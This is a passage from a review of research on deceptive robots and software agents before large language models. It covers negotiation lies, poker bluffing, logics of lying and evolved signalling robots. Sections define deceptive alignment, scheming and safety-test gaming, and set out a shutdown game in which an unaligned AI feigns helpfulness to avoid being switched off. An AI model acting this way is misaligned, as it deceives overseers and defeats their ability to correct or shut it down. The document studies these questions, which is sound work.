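# Research on Deceptive Robots and Software Agents Before Large Language Models

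## What counted as machine deception, and who studied it

Machine deception is behaviour by a robot or computer program that leads a person or another machine to a false belief or a mistaken action. Researchers in several fields built, evolved and analysed deceptive machines between about 1990 and 2018, before large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and converse) came to dominate artificial intelligence. In one experiment, a small robot drove towards a hiding place, knocked over a coloured marker on the way, then turned and hid elsewhere. A second robot used the fallen marker to infer where the first had gone, and searched the wrong place.

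Wagner and Arkin, who ran the experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, call the robot's behavior deception in their paper *Acting Deceptively*. In ordinary speech, the word implies a mind that wants another mind to be wrong, and few people would attribute such a mind to a toy-sized robot. Whether the robot deceived depends on which of two definitions is used.

### The functional and the intentional definition

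Wagner and Arkin took their definition of deception, "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", from Bond and Robinson's 1988 work on the evolution of deceit in species from plants to people. They break it into five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the mark (the person, robot or program to be deceived) receives it, interprets it and acts differently as a result. Deception that doesn't require the deceiver to want or believe anything is called functional deception. For example, a predator does not strike a grasshopper because its colour and shape look like moss and rock.

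Philosophers have given the idea a mathematical form. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out a version that they trace to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ],

where P(q) is the probability of the state before the message and P(q | m) its probability afterwards. Suppose that one corner in four holds food, and that a flash of light in a corner raises the probability of food there to one half. The flash carries log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit in favour of food. If the corner is in fact empty, the flash carries misinformation, because it has made a false state more probable. On Skyrms's account the flash is deceptive if, in addition, messages of its type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

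The conditions about benefit and harm are meant to separate deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it has mistaken a shadow for a leopard also spreads misinformation, but nobody would call that deception. Artiga and Paternotte think benefit and harm are the wrong criteria, because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes harm the liar. They propose instead that a state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming and does misinform. A thing's function is whatever explains why it exists, such as natural selection for the grasshopper's colouring or a designer's purpose for a tool. They concede that they found no case in nature of deception that harms the deceiver, and had to invent some.

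Such cases are easier to find among machines. Wagner and Arkin themselves suggest that a rescue robot might have to deceive a panicking victim to get the victim's cooperation, and in that case the victim benefits most. Bond and Robinson's wording still fits if the completed rescue counts as a benefit to the robot, but then almost anything a designer wants from a robot would count as a benefit to it.

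The other definition starts from human lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary definition of a lie as a false statement made "with the intention to deceive", and adds that philosophers have not agreed on a definition. In most accounts of human deception, the deceiver intends the other person to end up with a false belief. Applied to machines, this means that a machine deceives intentionally only if it represents what its target believes and acts in order to make that belief false.

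A camouflaged grasshopper deceives functionally but not intentionally, since it has no idea what a bird believes. A person who lies to spare a friend's feelings, and is worse off for it later, deceives intentionally, but the lie does not meet the functional definition, which requires a benefit to the communicator. An ordinary selfish lie satisfies both definitions. Some philosophers prefer a single theory, and *Deception as mimicry*, a philosophical paper, treats intentional deception as one variety of functional deception.

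Representing what others believe, want or know is part of what psychologists call theory of mind. Researchers have long looked for evidence of it in animal deception, but have found that evidence hard to interpret. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, collected field records from many primatologists and defined tactical deception as the use of an "honest" act from an animal's normal repertoire, in a different context, to mislead familiar individuals. An animal can meet that definition without any concept of belief. Artiga and Paternotte retell the case of Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival called Nikkie and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. Yeroen may have understood what Nikkie would think, or he may just have learned that limping near Nikkie led to fewer attacks. His behaviour would be the same in either case.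 A machine's behaviour can be just as ambiguous, but an engineer can inspect the mechanism that produces it.

Examining a machine's internals settles some cases quickly. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved robots that shone a blue light far from food while other robots were still attracted to blue light. Each robot's controller had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, thirty connections in all, with no memory beyond a fading trace of its last contact with food or poison. Such a network cannot represent what another robot believes, so the deception was only functional.

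The hiding robot is harder to classify. It had a partner model, an internal description of what the other robot could do and what it stood to gain, and a table of probabilities linking each pattern of fallen markers to a hiding place. It used these to calculate which pattern would send the seeker elsewhere. This meets a minimal reading of the intentional definition. But the programmers had supplied the seeker's possible moves, its gains and losses, and the aim of staying hidden, so "intentional" here describes the form of a calculation and does not imply desire or awareness.

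Deceivers also differ in how much they know about the mark. Wagner and Arkin point out that camouflage works only on a mark with the right senses. Colouring that hides an object from an eye does not hide it from an infrared camera. In their view, a camouflaged animal therefore has a kind of tacit knowledge of its predator, though this knowledge is in its skin and came from natural selection. *Evolution and Function of Deception*, a survey from sociobiology, divides this range into four levels: misleading bodily form, fixed patterns of action, learned behaviour, and tactical deliberation. Machines of the period reached the first three levels but arguably not the fourth, though the hiding robot and the planning programs came closest.

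### Cues and signals, hiding and showing

Biologists distinguish cues from signals. A cue gives away information inadvertently, as a crowd of feeding birds gives away the position of food. A signal is behaviour that selection or design has shaped to affect what others do. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes how a cue became a signal among robots. The robots at first flashed blue light at random. As they became better at finding food and staying beside it, more of the flashes came from near the food, so the light became a cue to the food's position. Because the robots competed for space at the food, selection then favoured those that flashed less there. The light was now under selection for its effect on others, which made it a signal.

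A widely used biological definition of a signal, by John Maynard Smith and David Harper, also requires that the receiver's response has evolved to fit the signal. Artiga and Paternotte observe that mimicry doesn't meet this requirement, since birds have evolved no special response to insects that look like twigs, and they conclude that deception need not involve signals. Swarm roboticists, who build large groups of simple cooperating robots, use a different criterion. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a recent review, calls a communication a signal when the emitter produces it intentionally. The broader definition, behaviour shaped by selection or design, has the advantage of covering both evolved and programmed machines. Under this definition, a marker that a robot bumps on the way to its actual hiding place is a cue, while a marker it knocks over to mislead is a signal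 made to look like a cue.

A second pair of terms comes from the study of war and espionage. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance from the US National Academies, divides deception into dissimulation (hiding or withholding information) and simulation (presenting something false). The 1982 book *Cheating*, by J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, makes the same division under the names "hiding the real" and "showing the false", and splits each into three.

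Hiding can mean masking (a nearly transparent fish), repackaging (an insect that looks like a stick) or dazzling, where the target knows something is there but cannot make it out. Bell and Whaley's wartime example of dazzling is General Patton's move north in 1944. The Germans were bound to notice the radio traffic, so the planners sent movement orders to five versions of Patton's army, four of which did not exist. Showing can mean mimicking (a hunter's duck call), inventing (the corpse with false papers that British intelligence let wash up in Spain) or decoying (a bird that flutters away as if crippled to draw a predator from its nest).

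According to Bell and Whaley, showing always hides something too, but hiding almost never involves showing. Mitri and colleagues' robots dissimulated, or hid information, when they dimmed their lights near food. Floreano and colleagues' robots simulated, or showed something false, when they lit up far from food. The robot with the markers was a decoy. The difference matters for detection because an observer can check a false signal but may have no reason to notice a missing one.

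### The research communities

Misleading people was part of artificial intelligence almost from the start. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected a well-prepared machine to get some sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. From 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored a yearly contest based on this game, and entrants wrote many of their programs' evasive replies by hand.

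Theorists of multi-agent systems study programs that bargain or cooperate on behalf of different owners. In the late 1980s and the 1990s they studied lying by these programs, mostly in universities and on public research grants. They mainly wanted to prevent it by finding rules under which a self-interested program gains nothing from false statements. One of them, Cristiano Castelfranchi, predicted that artificial agents would deceive people and each other.

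Evolutionary roboticists, active from the early 1990s, breed robot controllers instead of writing them. They score a population of controllers, copy the best performers with random changes, and repeat. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes most of the work on evolved communication as a search for automatic design methods. Floreano and colleagues also had a biological aim, and used robots because highly social animals breed too slowly for experiments over hundreds of generations. The European Union and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded their study.

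Designers of military robots wanted machines that could survive among enemies. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work of Wagner and Arkin, whose running example is a valuable robot on a base about to fall to attackers. Designers of social robots had robots cheat at games or give people misleading feedback, and studied how people reacted. They shared conferences and sometimes laboratories with the military designers, but public science agencies usually funded them.

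Planning researchers write programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Some of them had long studied goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. In the 2010s, several groups took up the reverse problem and computed routes that leave an observer unsure of the agent's goal. Their motives included privacy and military use, and US defence research offices funded part of the work.

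Computer-security engineers had the most practical experience with machine deception. They were planting false files for intruders in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s they had ready-made decoy systems, called honeypots, which make intruders reveal themselves or waste effort. Government laboratories, volunteers and, later, security companies built them.

Machine-learning researchers came to the subject late and partly by accident. In 2017 a group at Facebook trained programs to bargain in English and found that some feigned interest in items of no value to them so they could "concede" those items later.

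In the table below, "programmed" means that a person wrote the deceptive act, and "planned" means that the machine computed it from a goal and a model of the situation. "Evolved" means that selection produced it, and "learned" means that training did.

| Community | What deceived whom | Origin of the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-game contestants | A text program deceived a human judge about being human | Programmed |
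| Multi-agent theorists | A negotiating program deceived another about its tasks or wishes | Planned, mostly on paper |
| Evolutionary roboticists | Robots deceived competing robots about food | Evolved |
| Military roboticists | A hiding robot deceived a searching robot | Planned, with learned marker patterns |
| Social roboticists | A robot deceived a human player or patient | Programmed |
| Planning researchers | A moving agent deceived an observer about its destination | Planned |
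| Security engineers | A decoy computer deceived an intruder | Programmed |
| Machine-learning researchers | A bargaining program deceived its partner about what it valued | Learned |

### Terms from current AI safety research

Recent definitions of AI deception stay close to the functional one. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system, which nearly repeats Bond and Robinson's wording. Park, Goldstein and colleagues' earlier survey, also called *AI deception* (2024), omits the benefit and requires only that the system systematically induces false beliefs towards some end other than the truth. The more specific worries concern what a system does while people train or examine it.

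Deceptive alignment, a term that came into use in 2019, is a hypothesis about training. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well. During training, the system might acquire a goal its developers did not intend, and also come to represent the fact that they will change it if it acts on that goal. Behaving as they wish would then protect the goal from change, and the system could act on it later, when it expected no correction.

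Some writers use "scheming" to mean deceptive alignment, while others use it for any case in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not give it, for instance by concealing what it can do or disabling a monitor. Both senses count as intentional deception, because the system has to represent what its overseers believe or will do.

Test gaming means behaving well when tested or observed, but not in normal operation. Park and colleagues list "cheating the safety test" among the deception techniques that AI systems can learn. A system can do this without representing the examiner if test conditions differ detectably from ordinary use and selection or training has rewarded good behaviour only under test conditions.

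## Theory: when lying pays a negotiating or game-playing agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers used it to work out, without building an agent, when deception would benefit one. They wrote down what each agent could do, what it knew and what each outcome was worth to it, then calculated whether a lie would leave it better off. They applied this method to negotiation, where an agent can misstate its needs, and to card games, where a bet can misrepresent a hand. Logicians worked on exact definitions of lying and related acts.

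### Hidden and invented letters

Programs that belong to different owners can often save effort by swapping jobs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, represented two such programs as postmen, A and B. Each must deliver some letters and return to the post office. Effort is measured only by distance walked, and the postmen may exchange letters before setting out. A postman's gain from a deal is the walking distance it saves compared with working alone. Neither accepts a deal that makes it walk farther than it would alone. They choose the acceptable deal with the largest product of the two gains, a standard solution to bargaining problems that John Nash proposed. If two mirror-image deals tie, they toss a coin.

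Suppose the road is a ring with eight stops one unit apart, numbered clockwise from the post office at 0 to stop 7. A has letters for stops 1 and 5, and B has one for stop 4. Alone, each would walk 8 units. One walk round the ring delivers everything, so if both are honest they toss a coin and the loser does the walk. Each therefore expects to walk 4 units instead of 8, a gain of 4.

Now suppose that A hides the letter for stop 1. To deliver only the letter for stop 5, A would walk 3 units anticlockwise and 3 back, 6 in all, so A can reasonably refuse to walk the whole ring. B has to walk 8 units anyway and loses nothing by taking A's declared letter, so B delivers it along with its own mail. A walks only 2 units, to stop 1 and back. A's gain rises from 4 to 6, and B's falls from 4 to 0. B cannot find out about the lie, because the hidden letter never comes up in the negotiation.

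A change in the bargaining rules removes the profit. Zlotkin and Rosenschein let the postmen offer "mixed" deals, in which a weighted coin decides who does which share of the work. Let p be the probability that A walks the ring. Under this rule the postmen end up with equal gains, as far as their declared letters show. A has declared letters worth a walk of 6 and B letters worth a walk of 8, so

6 − 8p = 8 − 8(1 − p), which gives p = 3/8.

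A now walks the 8-unit ring with probability 3/8, and otherwise still has to make the secret trip of 2 units. Its expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units, so it gains 3.75, slightly less than the 4 it would have gained by being honest.

An agent can also gain by inventing a task. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives an example in which two postmen, A and B, each have letters for the same two addresses, on separate roads. The round trip is 2 units to one address and 4 to the other. Honest postmen toss a coin for the short trip, and each saves 3 units of travel on average compared with delivering all of its own letters. If A claims to have another letter, for a distant house further along the short road, B will refuse to go that way, since the trip would be longer than doing all of its own work.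 A gets the short road, turns back at the real address and saves 4 units. This "phantom" letter is risky in mixed deals, where a coin decides who makes which deliveries, because B may be assigned to deliver it and will then ask for a letter that does not exist. If the penalty for exposed lies is large enough, A can expect to lose by inventing the letter.

### Rules that remove the gain from lying

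Economists call rules incentive compatible if telling the truth is each participant's best strategy. The usual example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour of computer time is worth $10 to a program. If the program bids $7, the lie matters only when the best rival bid is between $7 and $10. With a rival at $8, for example, the program loses an hour it could have had for $8. If it bids $12, the lie matters only when the best rival bid is between $10 and $12, and the program then pays more than the hour is worth. An honest bid is therefore best whatever the others do, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. In an auction where winners pay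 their own bids, an honest winner gains nothing, so bidders have a reason to understate. The second-price rule removes only the bidders' reason to lie, and a dishonest auctioneer could still profit by inventing a rival bid of $9.90.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted rules of this kind for negotiating programs, but set a slightly weaker standard, that honesty be the best policy when the other side is honest too. They imagined company representatives meeting to agree on a protocol before each wrote their own program. A representative would want to know, in their words, "Should I, myself, design my agent to be secretive or deceptive?"

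In 1989 they had proved that no safe and profitable lie exists if the agents always settle on an "all-or-nothing" deal, in which a weighted coin decides who does everything. They conjectured that the same held for mixed deals in general, but the 1996 paper gives a counterexample in which hiding a letter is profitable. The theorem also needed revision, because it covered only hidden letters and letters that A could not produce. *The case of the lying postman*, a 1993 journal article, added decoys, which are false letters that their inventor can write on the spot if the other postman asks for them.

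The 1996 paper gives a numerical example of a decoy under all-or-nothing deals. Delivering A's letters takes 6 units of walking, delivering B's takes 4, and delivering all of them together takes 7. If both agents are honest, A does everything with probability 9/14, and each gains 1.5. A then adds a decoy letter for a house on its own route. This leaves A's own round at 6 units but raises the apparent length of the combined round from 7 to 9. A now does everything with probability 11/18 but walks only the real 7 units when it does, so its gain is 6 − 7 × 11/18, or about 1.72. B's gain falls to 0.5. Even without knowing B's letters, A can construct a decoy that may increase its gain and will never reduce it, as long as it knows that its own round is longer than B's.

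Whether the decoy works depends on how costs combine. Write c(X) for the cost of a set of tasks X. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three increasingly narrow classes:

- Costs are *subadditive* if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Postal rounds on any road map have this property.
- Costs are *concave* if extra tasks Z never add more to a large set Y than to a smaller set X inside it: c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Searches of a shared database qualify, and so do postal rounds on a map without loops.
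- Costs are *modular* if the only saving comes from tasks that appear in both sets: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Sending faxes is an example if each connection has a fixed price.

The decoy worked because the map had a loop, which made the costs non-concave. The false letter added nothing to A's round but added 2 units to the larger one. The table below lists the lies that can benefit an agent in each class under each bargaining rule.

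| Bargaining rule | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division of tasks | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden |
| Any division, with a weighted coin | Hidden, decoy; phantom if unpunished | Hidden | Hidden |
| One agent does everything, with a weighted coin | Decoy; phantom if unpunished | None | None |

These results rest on strong assumptions. An agent can lie about its tasks but cannot break a promise to deliver. Nobody discovers a lie after the negotiation ends, and each negotiation stands alone, so a liar has no reputation to lose. The agents' tasks also never conflict. Zlotkin and Rosenschein dropped this last assumption in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991), where agents rearrange toy blocks and may want incompatible arrangements. They again found that lying could benefit an agent in some scenarios.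 Their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter* brought this research together.

### Why a bluff works on someone who expects it

A negotiation protocol can sometimes make honesty the best strategy, but in poker an honest player loses. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced the game to three cards so that he could solve it completely. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one card from a pack numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player passes or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player must call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). After a pass, the second player may also pass, or may bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

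Nobody should call with a 1, which always loses, or fold a 3, which always wins. The interesting choices are whether to bet with a 1, which is a bluff, and whether to call with a 2. Kuhn looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy:

- after a pass, always bet with a 3, never with a 2, and with a 1 one time in three;
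- after a bet, call with a 2 one time in three.

The first player may open with a bet when holding a 3 with any probability γ, but must then bluff when holding a 1 with probability γ/3. After passing with a 2, it must call a bet with probability (γ + 1)/3. Playing this way, it loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

To see why the bluff survives exposure, suppose that the first player holds a 2, has passed, and now faces a bet. The second player holds a 1 or a 3 with equal probability. Since it bets on every 3 and on a third of its 1s, three bets in four come from a 3. If the first player calls, the average result is

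1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1 chip.

Folding also loses 1 chip. Even if the first player knows exactly how often the second player bluffs, it gains nothing, because it doesn't know which bets are bluffs. If the second player bluffed more often, calling would be better than folding. If it bluffed less often, the first player could safely fold every 2, and the second player's 3s would win less.

A second player who holds a 1 loses 1 chip by passing and, against a first player who defends correctly, an average of 1 chip by bluffing. In *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*, Miao (2014) finds the same tie for the first player in a version with raises, where bluffing with the lowest card and checking it (declining to bet) both return −1. Bluffing is profitable because of its effect on other hands. Because some bets are bluffs, the opponent has to call some bets with a 2, and the second player wins more from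 those calls when holding a 3. Under Kuhn's payoffs, a second player who never bluffs but otherwise plays as well as possible loses 1/18 of a chip per hand against an opponent who knows this and adjusts, instead of winning 1/18.

A bet after a pass raises the probability of a 3 from 1/2 to 3/4 for an opponent holding a 2. In Skyrms's terms, the bet carries log₂ (0.75 / 0.5), or about 0.58 bits, of information in favour of a 3, which is misinformation when the bettor holds a 1. The first player can also mislead by passing with a 3, which Kuhn calls underbidding. This is dissimulation, whereas bluffing is simulation. At γ = 0 the first player underbids but never bluffs, and does as well as with any other equilibrium strategy.

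The right amount of bluffing depends on the stakes. If the opening stake is a and the bet is b, the second player should bluff with probability b/(2a + b) as long as b is less than 2a. Once the bet reaches twice the opening stake, neither player needs to bluff, and the second player can bet with a 3 and pass with everything else.

Full-scale poker has far too many hands to solve this way, but computers can approximate the solution. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands in 2017. Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game and refined the details during play. Its methods were not specific to poker, so its bluffs came from the calculation rather than from a rule to bluff. The poker magazine *Card Player* links its very large bluffs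 to hands in which Libratus held a card that the opponent would have needed for the best possible hand.

### Logics of lying

Game theorists describe a bluff by its payoffs and need not mention what the bluffer believes, whereas logicians began with belief. From 2010 the computer scientists Chiaki Sakama, Martin Caminada and Andreas Herzig developed a logic of dishonesty with symbols for belief, intention and communication. Let Bₐφ mean that agent a believes the statement φ, Sφ that a tells agent b that φ, and Iₐφ that a intends φ to be true. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The table gives simplified versions of the definitions, with a used-car seller as the example.

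| Act | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Sφ ∧ Bₐ¬φ ∧ IₐB_bφ | The seller calls the brakes new, believing that they are old |
| Bluff | Sφ ∧ ¬Bₐφ ∧ ¬Bₐ¬φ ∧ IₐB_bφ | The seller calls the brakes new, with no idea of their age |
| Half-truth | Sφ ∧ Bₐφ ∧ Bₐ¬ψ ∧ BₐB_b(φ → ψ) ∧ IₐB_bψ | The seller truthfully mentions a recent inspection, expecting the buyer to infer wrongly that the car passed |
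| Withheld information | Bₐφ ∧ ¬Sφ ∧ Iₐ¬B_bφ | The seller knows that the brakes are old and keeps quiet about it |

A bluffer in the logical sense has no opinion on whether what they say is true, an attitude the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A poker player who bluffs by betting on a 1, by contrast, knows that the card is a 1.

An agent with consistent beliefs can't lie to one listener by saying φ and to another by saying ¬φ unless it changes its mind in between. By definition, the first lie requires it to believe ¬φ and the second requires it to believe φ. But it can bluff both listeners this way, because the condition for a bluff stays the same when φ and ¬φ change places. An investigator who catches a program telling two customers opposite things therefore has evidence of dishonesty, but no evidence that both statements were lies.

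The definitions also allow for a lie that fails to deceive. A seller who calls the brakes new while wrongly believing they are old has lied, but the buyer is left with a true belief. Under the functional definition, this lie would count as deception only if it caused the buyer to act mistakenly.

In *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation among Dishonest Agents*, Sakama, Son and Pontelli (2011) added false and inaccurate statements to the knowledge bases of negotiating programs, which could use them to reach the outcomes they preferred. The approach combines the logicians' interest in what an agent believes with Zlotkin and Rosenschein's interest in what an agent can gain by lying.

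Belief in these logics is all or nothing, but a real listener may half-believe a claim. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) used probabilities instead in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* They challenged the "sincerity assumption", designers' habit of treating every message between programs as honest. In their model, the sender chooses a message by estimating its effect on the receiver's mind, given how plausible the content is and how well informed the source seems. They built a simulator of deceptive strategies called Mouth of Truth and applied it to a simplified version of Turing's imitation game. They then revised part of the method after an evaluation study.

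### What the calculations take as given

In all of these models, someone must supply the payoffs and the beliefs. Wagner and Arkin did this when they gave a robot a test for when to deceive, and security researchers do it when they use game theory to place decoys. The calculation shows which lies benefit the agent, but not whether a system that learns by trial and error will find them. For example, a program that rarely tries false claims might never learn to use the decoy letter. A program might also learn to deceive without anyone having done the calculation, as Facebook's negotiating programs did when they feigned interest in worthless items.

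Later work has carried the game-theoretic approach over to AI safety. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs. They represent a game as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and compare it with the same game after adding an arrow that shows the target the truth. At an equilibrium, a sender has an incentive to deceive a target about some fact if it meets these conditions:

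- the sender has an incentive to influence the target's decision;
- that incentive disappears if the target can observe the fact directly;
- the target would have acted differently after observing it.

Their main example is a shutdown game. An AI system is either aligned with human preferences or not, with equal probability, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. An aligned system gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by refusing, and the reverse is true for an unaligned system. Both kinds gain 10 for staying on and lose 10 for being shut down. The human gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a mistake.

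If systems acted on their preferences, the human could shut down every system that refused to help. An unaligned system would then score 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing, but −1 + 10 = 9 by helping, so it helps. Once aligned and unaligned systems both help, the human can't use helpfulness to tell them apart. The human's average score falls from 1 to 0, and leaving the system on is no worse than shutting it down. Neither side can improve its score by changing strategy alone, and the unaligned system stays on.

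This equilibrium depends on the share of systems that are unaligned. If it were more than half, the human would do better to shut down every system, and pretending to help would no longer protect the unaligned ones. Ward and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no agent can have an incentive, in their sense, to deceive a target about something the target observes at every decision. They also show that if the sender affects the target's payoff only through the target's own choices, a truthful sender allows the target to do as well as possible.

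Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining deception in structural causal games*, moved the definition to a richer model, the structural causal game, and used examples to test it against what philosophers require of a definition of deception. A structural causal game puts all randomness into separate background variables, so a researcher can hold chance fixed and ask what the target would have done with different information.

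Even the earlier definition covers more than the logicians' four acts. In one of the 2022 examples, an AI system has an incentive to keep a human from getting information that the system itself lacks. The system doesn't lie, bluff, tell a half-truth or withhold anything it believes, but the human still acts differently than they would have with the information.

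## Controlled evolution experiments with signalling robots

Evolution experiments test whether trial and error leads to deceptive signals that benefit the sender. Researchers breed robots or simulated animals for hundreds of generations, starting from random behaviour, and record which signals appear. They change one condition at a time to learn what makes the signals honest or misleading. Two laboratories in Lausanne, Switzerland, one in robotics and one in evolutionary biology, published the main experiments of this kind between 2007 and 2011.

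### Simulated signalling in the 1990s

Earlier researchers had evolved signals in computer simulations, often between agents with a common interest. In one simulation, females that could see but not move guided blind males towards them. Both sexes gained from meeting, so neither stood to gain from misleading the other.

De Bourcier and Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, studied a conflict instead. Thirty simulated animals competed for food on a flat plane. Each had a level of aggression A, which made it more likely to move towards rivals, and each broadcast a signal of its aggression to every animal in sight. Two animals that touched were fighting, and both lost a lot of energy. An inherited number C, between 0 and 100, set the amount of exaggeration:

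signal = A + (C / 100) × A.

Nobody scored the animals. Those that ran out of energy died, and those that stored enough produced an offspring, sometimes with a mutated C.

De Bourcier and Wheeler tested the handicap principle, the biologist Amotz Zahavi's idea that signals stay reliable if sending them handicaps the sender enough. When each unit of signal used 0.002 units of energy, the most extreme bluffers, which overstated their aggression by 75 to 100%, did best in every run. When signalling used a hundred times as much energy, animals that exaggerated by less than half took over, although some bluffing was still advantageous. When it used much more than that, the whole population died out.

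In a second experiment the receivers could evolve too. Each animal multiplied incoming signals by an inherited weight between 0 and 2. When the signalling cost was low, heavy bluffing usually coexisted with receivers that gave signals the greatest weight. De Bourcier and Wheeler attribute this to the animals having no other information about a rival, so that those that ignored signals risked more fights. It probably also mattered that exaggerated signals still rose and fell with real aggression, and so remained informative. When the signalling cost was high, most animals understated their aggression and most receivers amplified what they heard. A sender that signals half its aggression to a receiver that doubles it produces the same reaction as an honest signal taken at face value, at half the signalling cost. *How Not to Murder Your Neighbor* (1995), a journal article by the same two researchers,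 reports related experiments.

Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, found much less room for signalling between opponents. In Noble's game, a signaller knows whether some state is "high" (it has found food, for example) or "low", and can send a signal at a cost C_S. The receiver can respond at a cost C_R. A response in the high state is worth P_S to the signaller and P_R to the receiver. Honest signalling is stable only if

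P_S > C_S > 0 and P_R > C_R > 0,

which means that both sides must gain. Noble then evolved populations of 100 players for 500 generations under 121 combinations of payoffs, with 25 runs of each. Lasting communication appeared only where both sides gained. Close to the boundary of that region it sometimes flickered on and off.

The two results are compatible. Bluffing lasted in de Bourcier and Wheeler's world, where an animal that ignored a threat might walk into a fight, whereas a receiver in Noble's game can safely ignore a signal.

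Quinn (2001) pointed out in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* that these models were limited because their agents came with potential signals that had no function except signalling. Such a signal has no meaning until a population evolves one for it. Animals, by contrast, constantly give away information while doing other things. The Lausanne robots also had a purpose-built signal, a blue light, but a robot's location when it lit up could reveal information that its designers had not built in.

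### The arena and the four kinds of colony

Floreano and colleagues used a physics-based simulation of a real tracked robot, 12 centimetres across, with a 360-degree camera and a ring that could glow blue. Ten robots started each trial at random positions in an arena three metres square. A food source stood near one corner and a poison source near the opposite corner. Both shone red and were visible from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison.

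Each robot was scored 20 times a second, gaining a point if it was on the grey paper by the food and losing one if it was on the black paper. Its final score was the total over ten one-minute trials. Emitting light did not itself lower a robot's score. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

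Two of the controller's ten inputs registered contact with food and poison. The other eight gave the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two of the three outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched the robot's own light on and off. The robot's genome consisted of the strengths of the thirty connections, which were random in the first generation.

Floreano and colleagues varied how they chose the parents of each new generation and how closely the robots in a colony were related. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. Under individual-level selection, the 200 best scorers among all 1,000 robots became parents, whichever colony they came from. Under colony-level selection, every robot in the 20 colonies with the highest average scores became a parent. The robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated. The researchers ran each of the four combinations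 20 times for 500 generations, starting each run from new random genomes. In control runs, the robots' lights did not work.

A simple example shows why these conditions should matter. Suppose one robot in a colony of ten has found the food. If its light attracts seven more, the robots' average gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 points per time step. Under colony-level selection, this makes every member, including the signaller, more likely to become a parent. Under individual-level selection, the signaller gains nothing from the seven newcomers and may get pushed off the food. If the newcomers are its clones, though, their points help pass on the genome they share with it.

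| Colony members | Parents chosen by | Where robots lit up | Effect of working lights on colony scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony average | Near the food, or near the poison | Higher |
| Clones | Own score | Near the food, or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony average | Near the food, or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Own score | Mostly away from the food | Lower |

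Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), covers the whole series of experiments. It reports that the gains in the first three treatments were between 7.1% and 16.7%, and that the loss in the last was 4.7%.

Honest signalling took two forms. Among clones under colony-level selection, robots in 12 replicates lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. According to Mitri, colonies that signalled food did better, averaging 0.43 against 0.33 for those that signalled poison, on a scale where 1 means an entire trial spent at the food. Even so, no population in this treatment switched codes during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have disrupted signalling that already worked.

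Colony-level selection made unrelated robots honest, but it was an inefficient way to breed good foragers. In the control runs without lights, unrelated robots selected by colony had the lowest scores. A likely reason is that a poor forager became a parent whenever its companions did well.

### Why robots kept following the light

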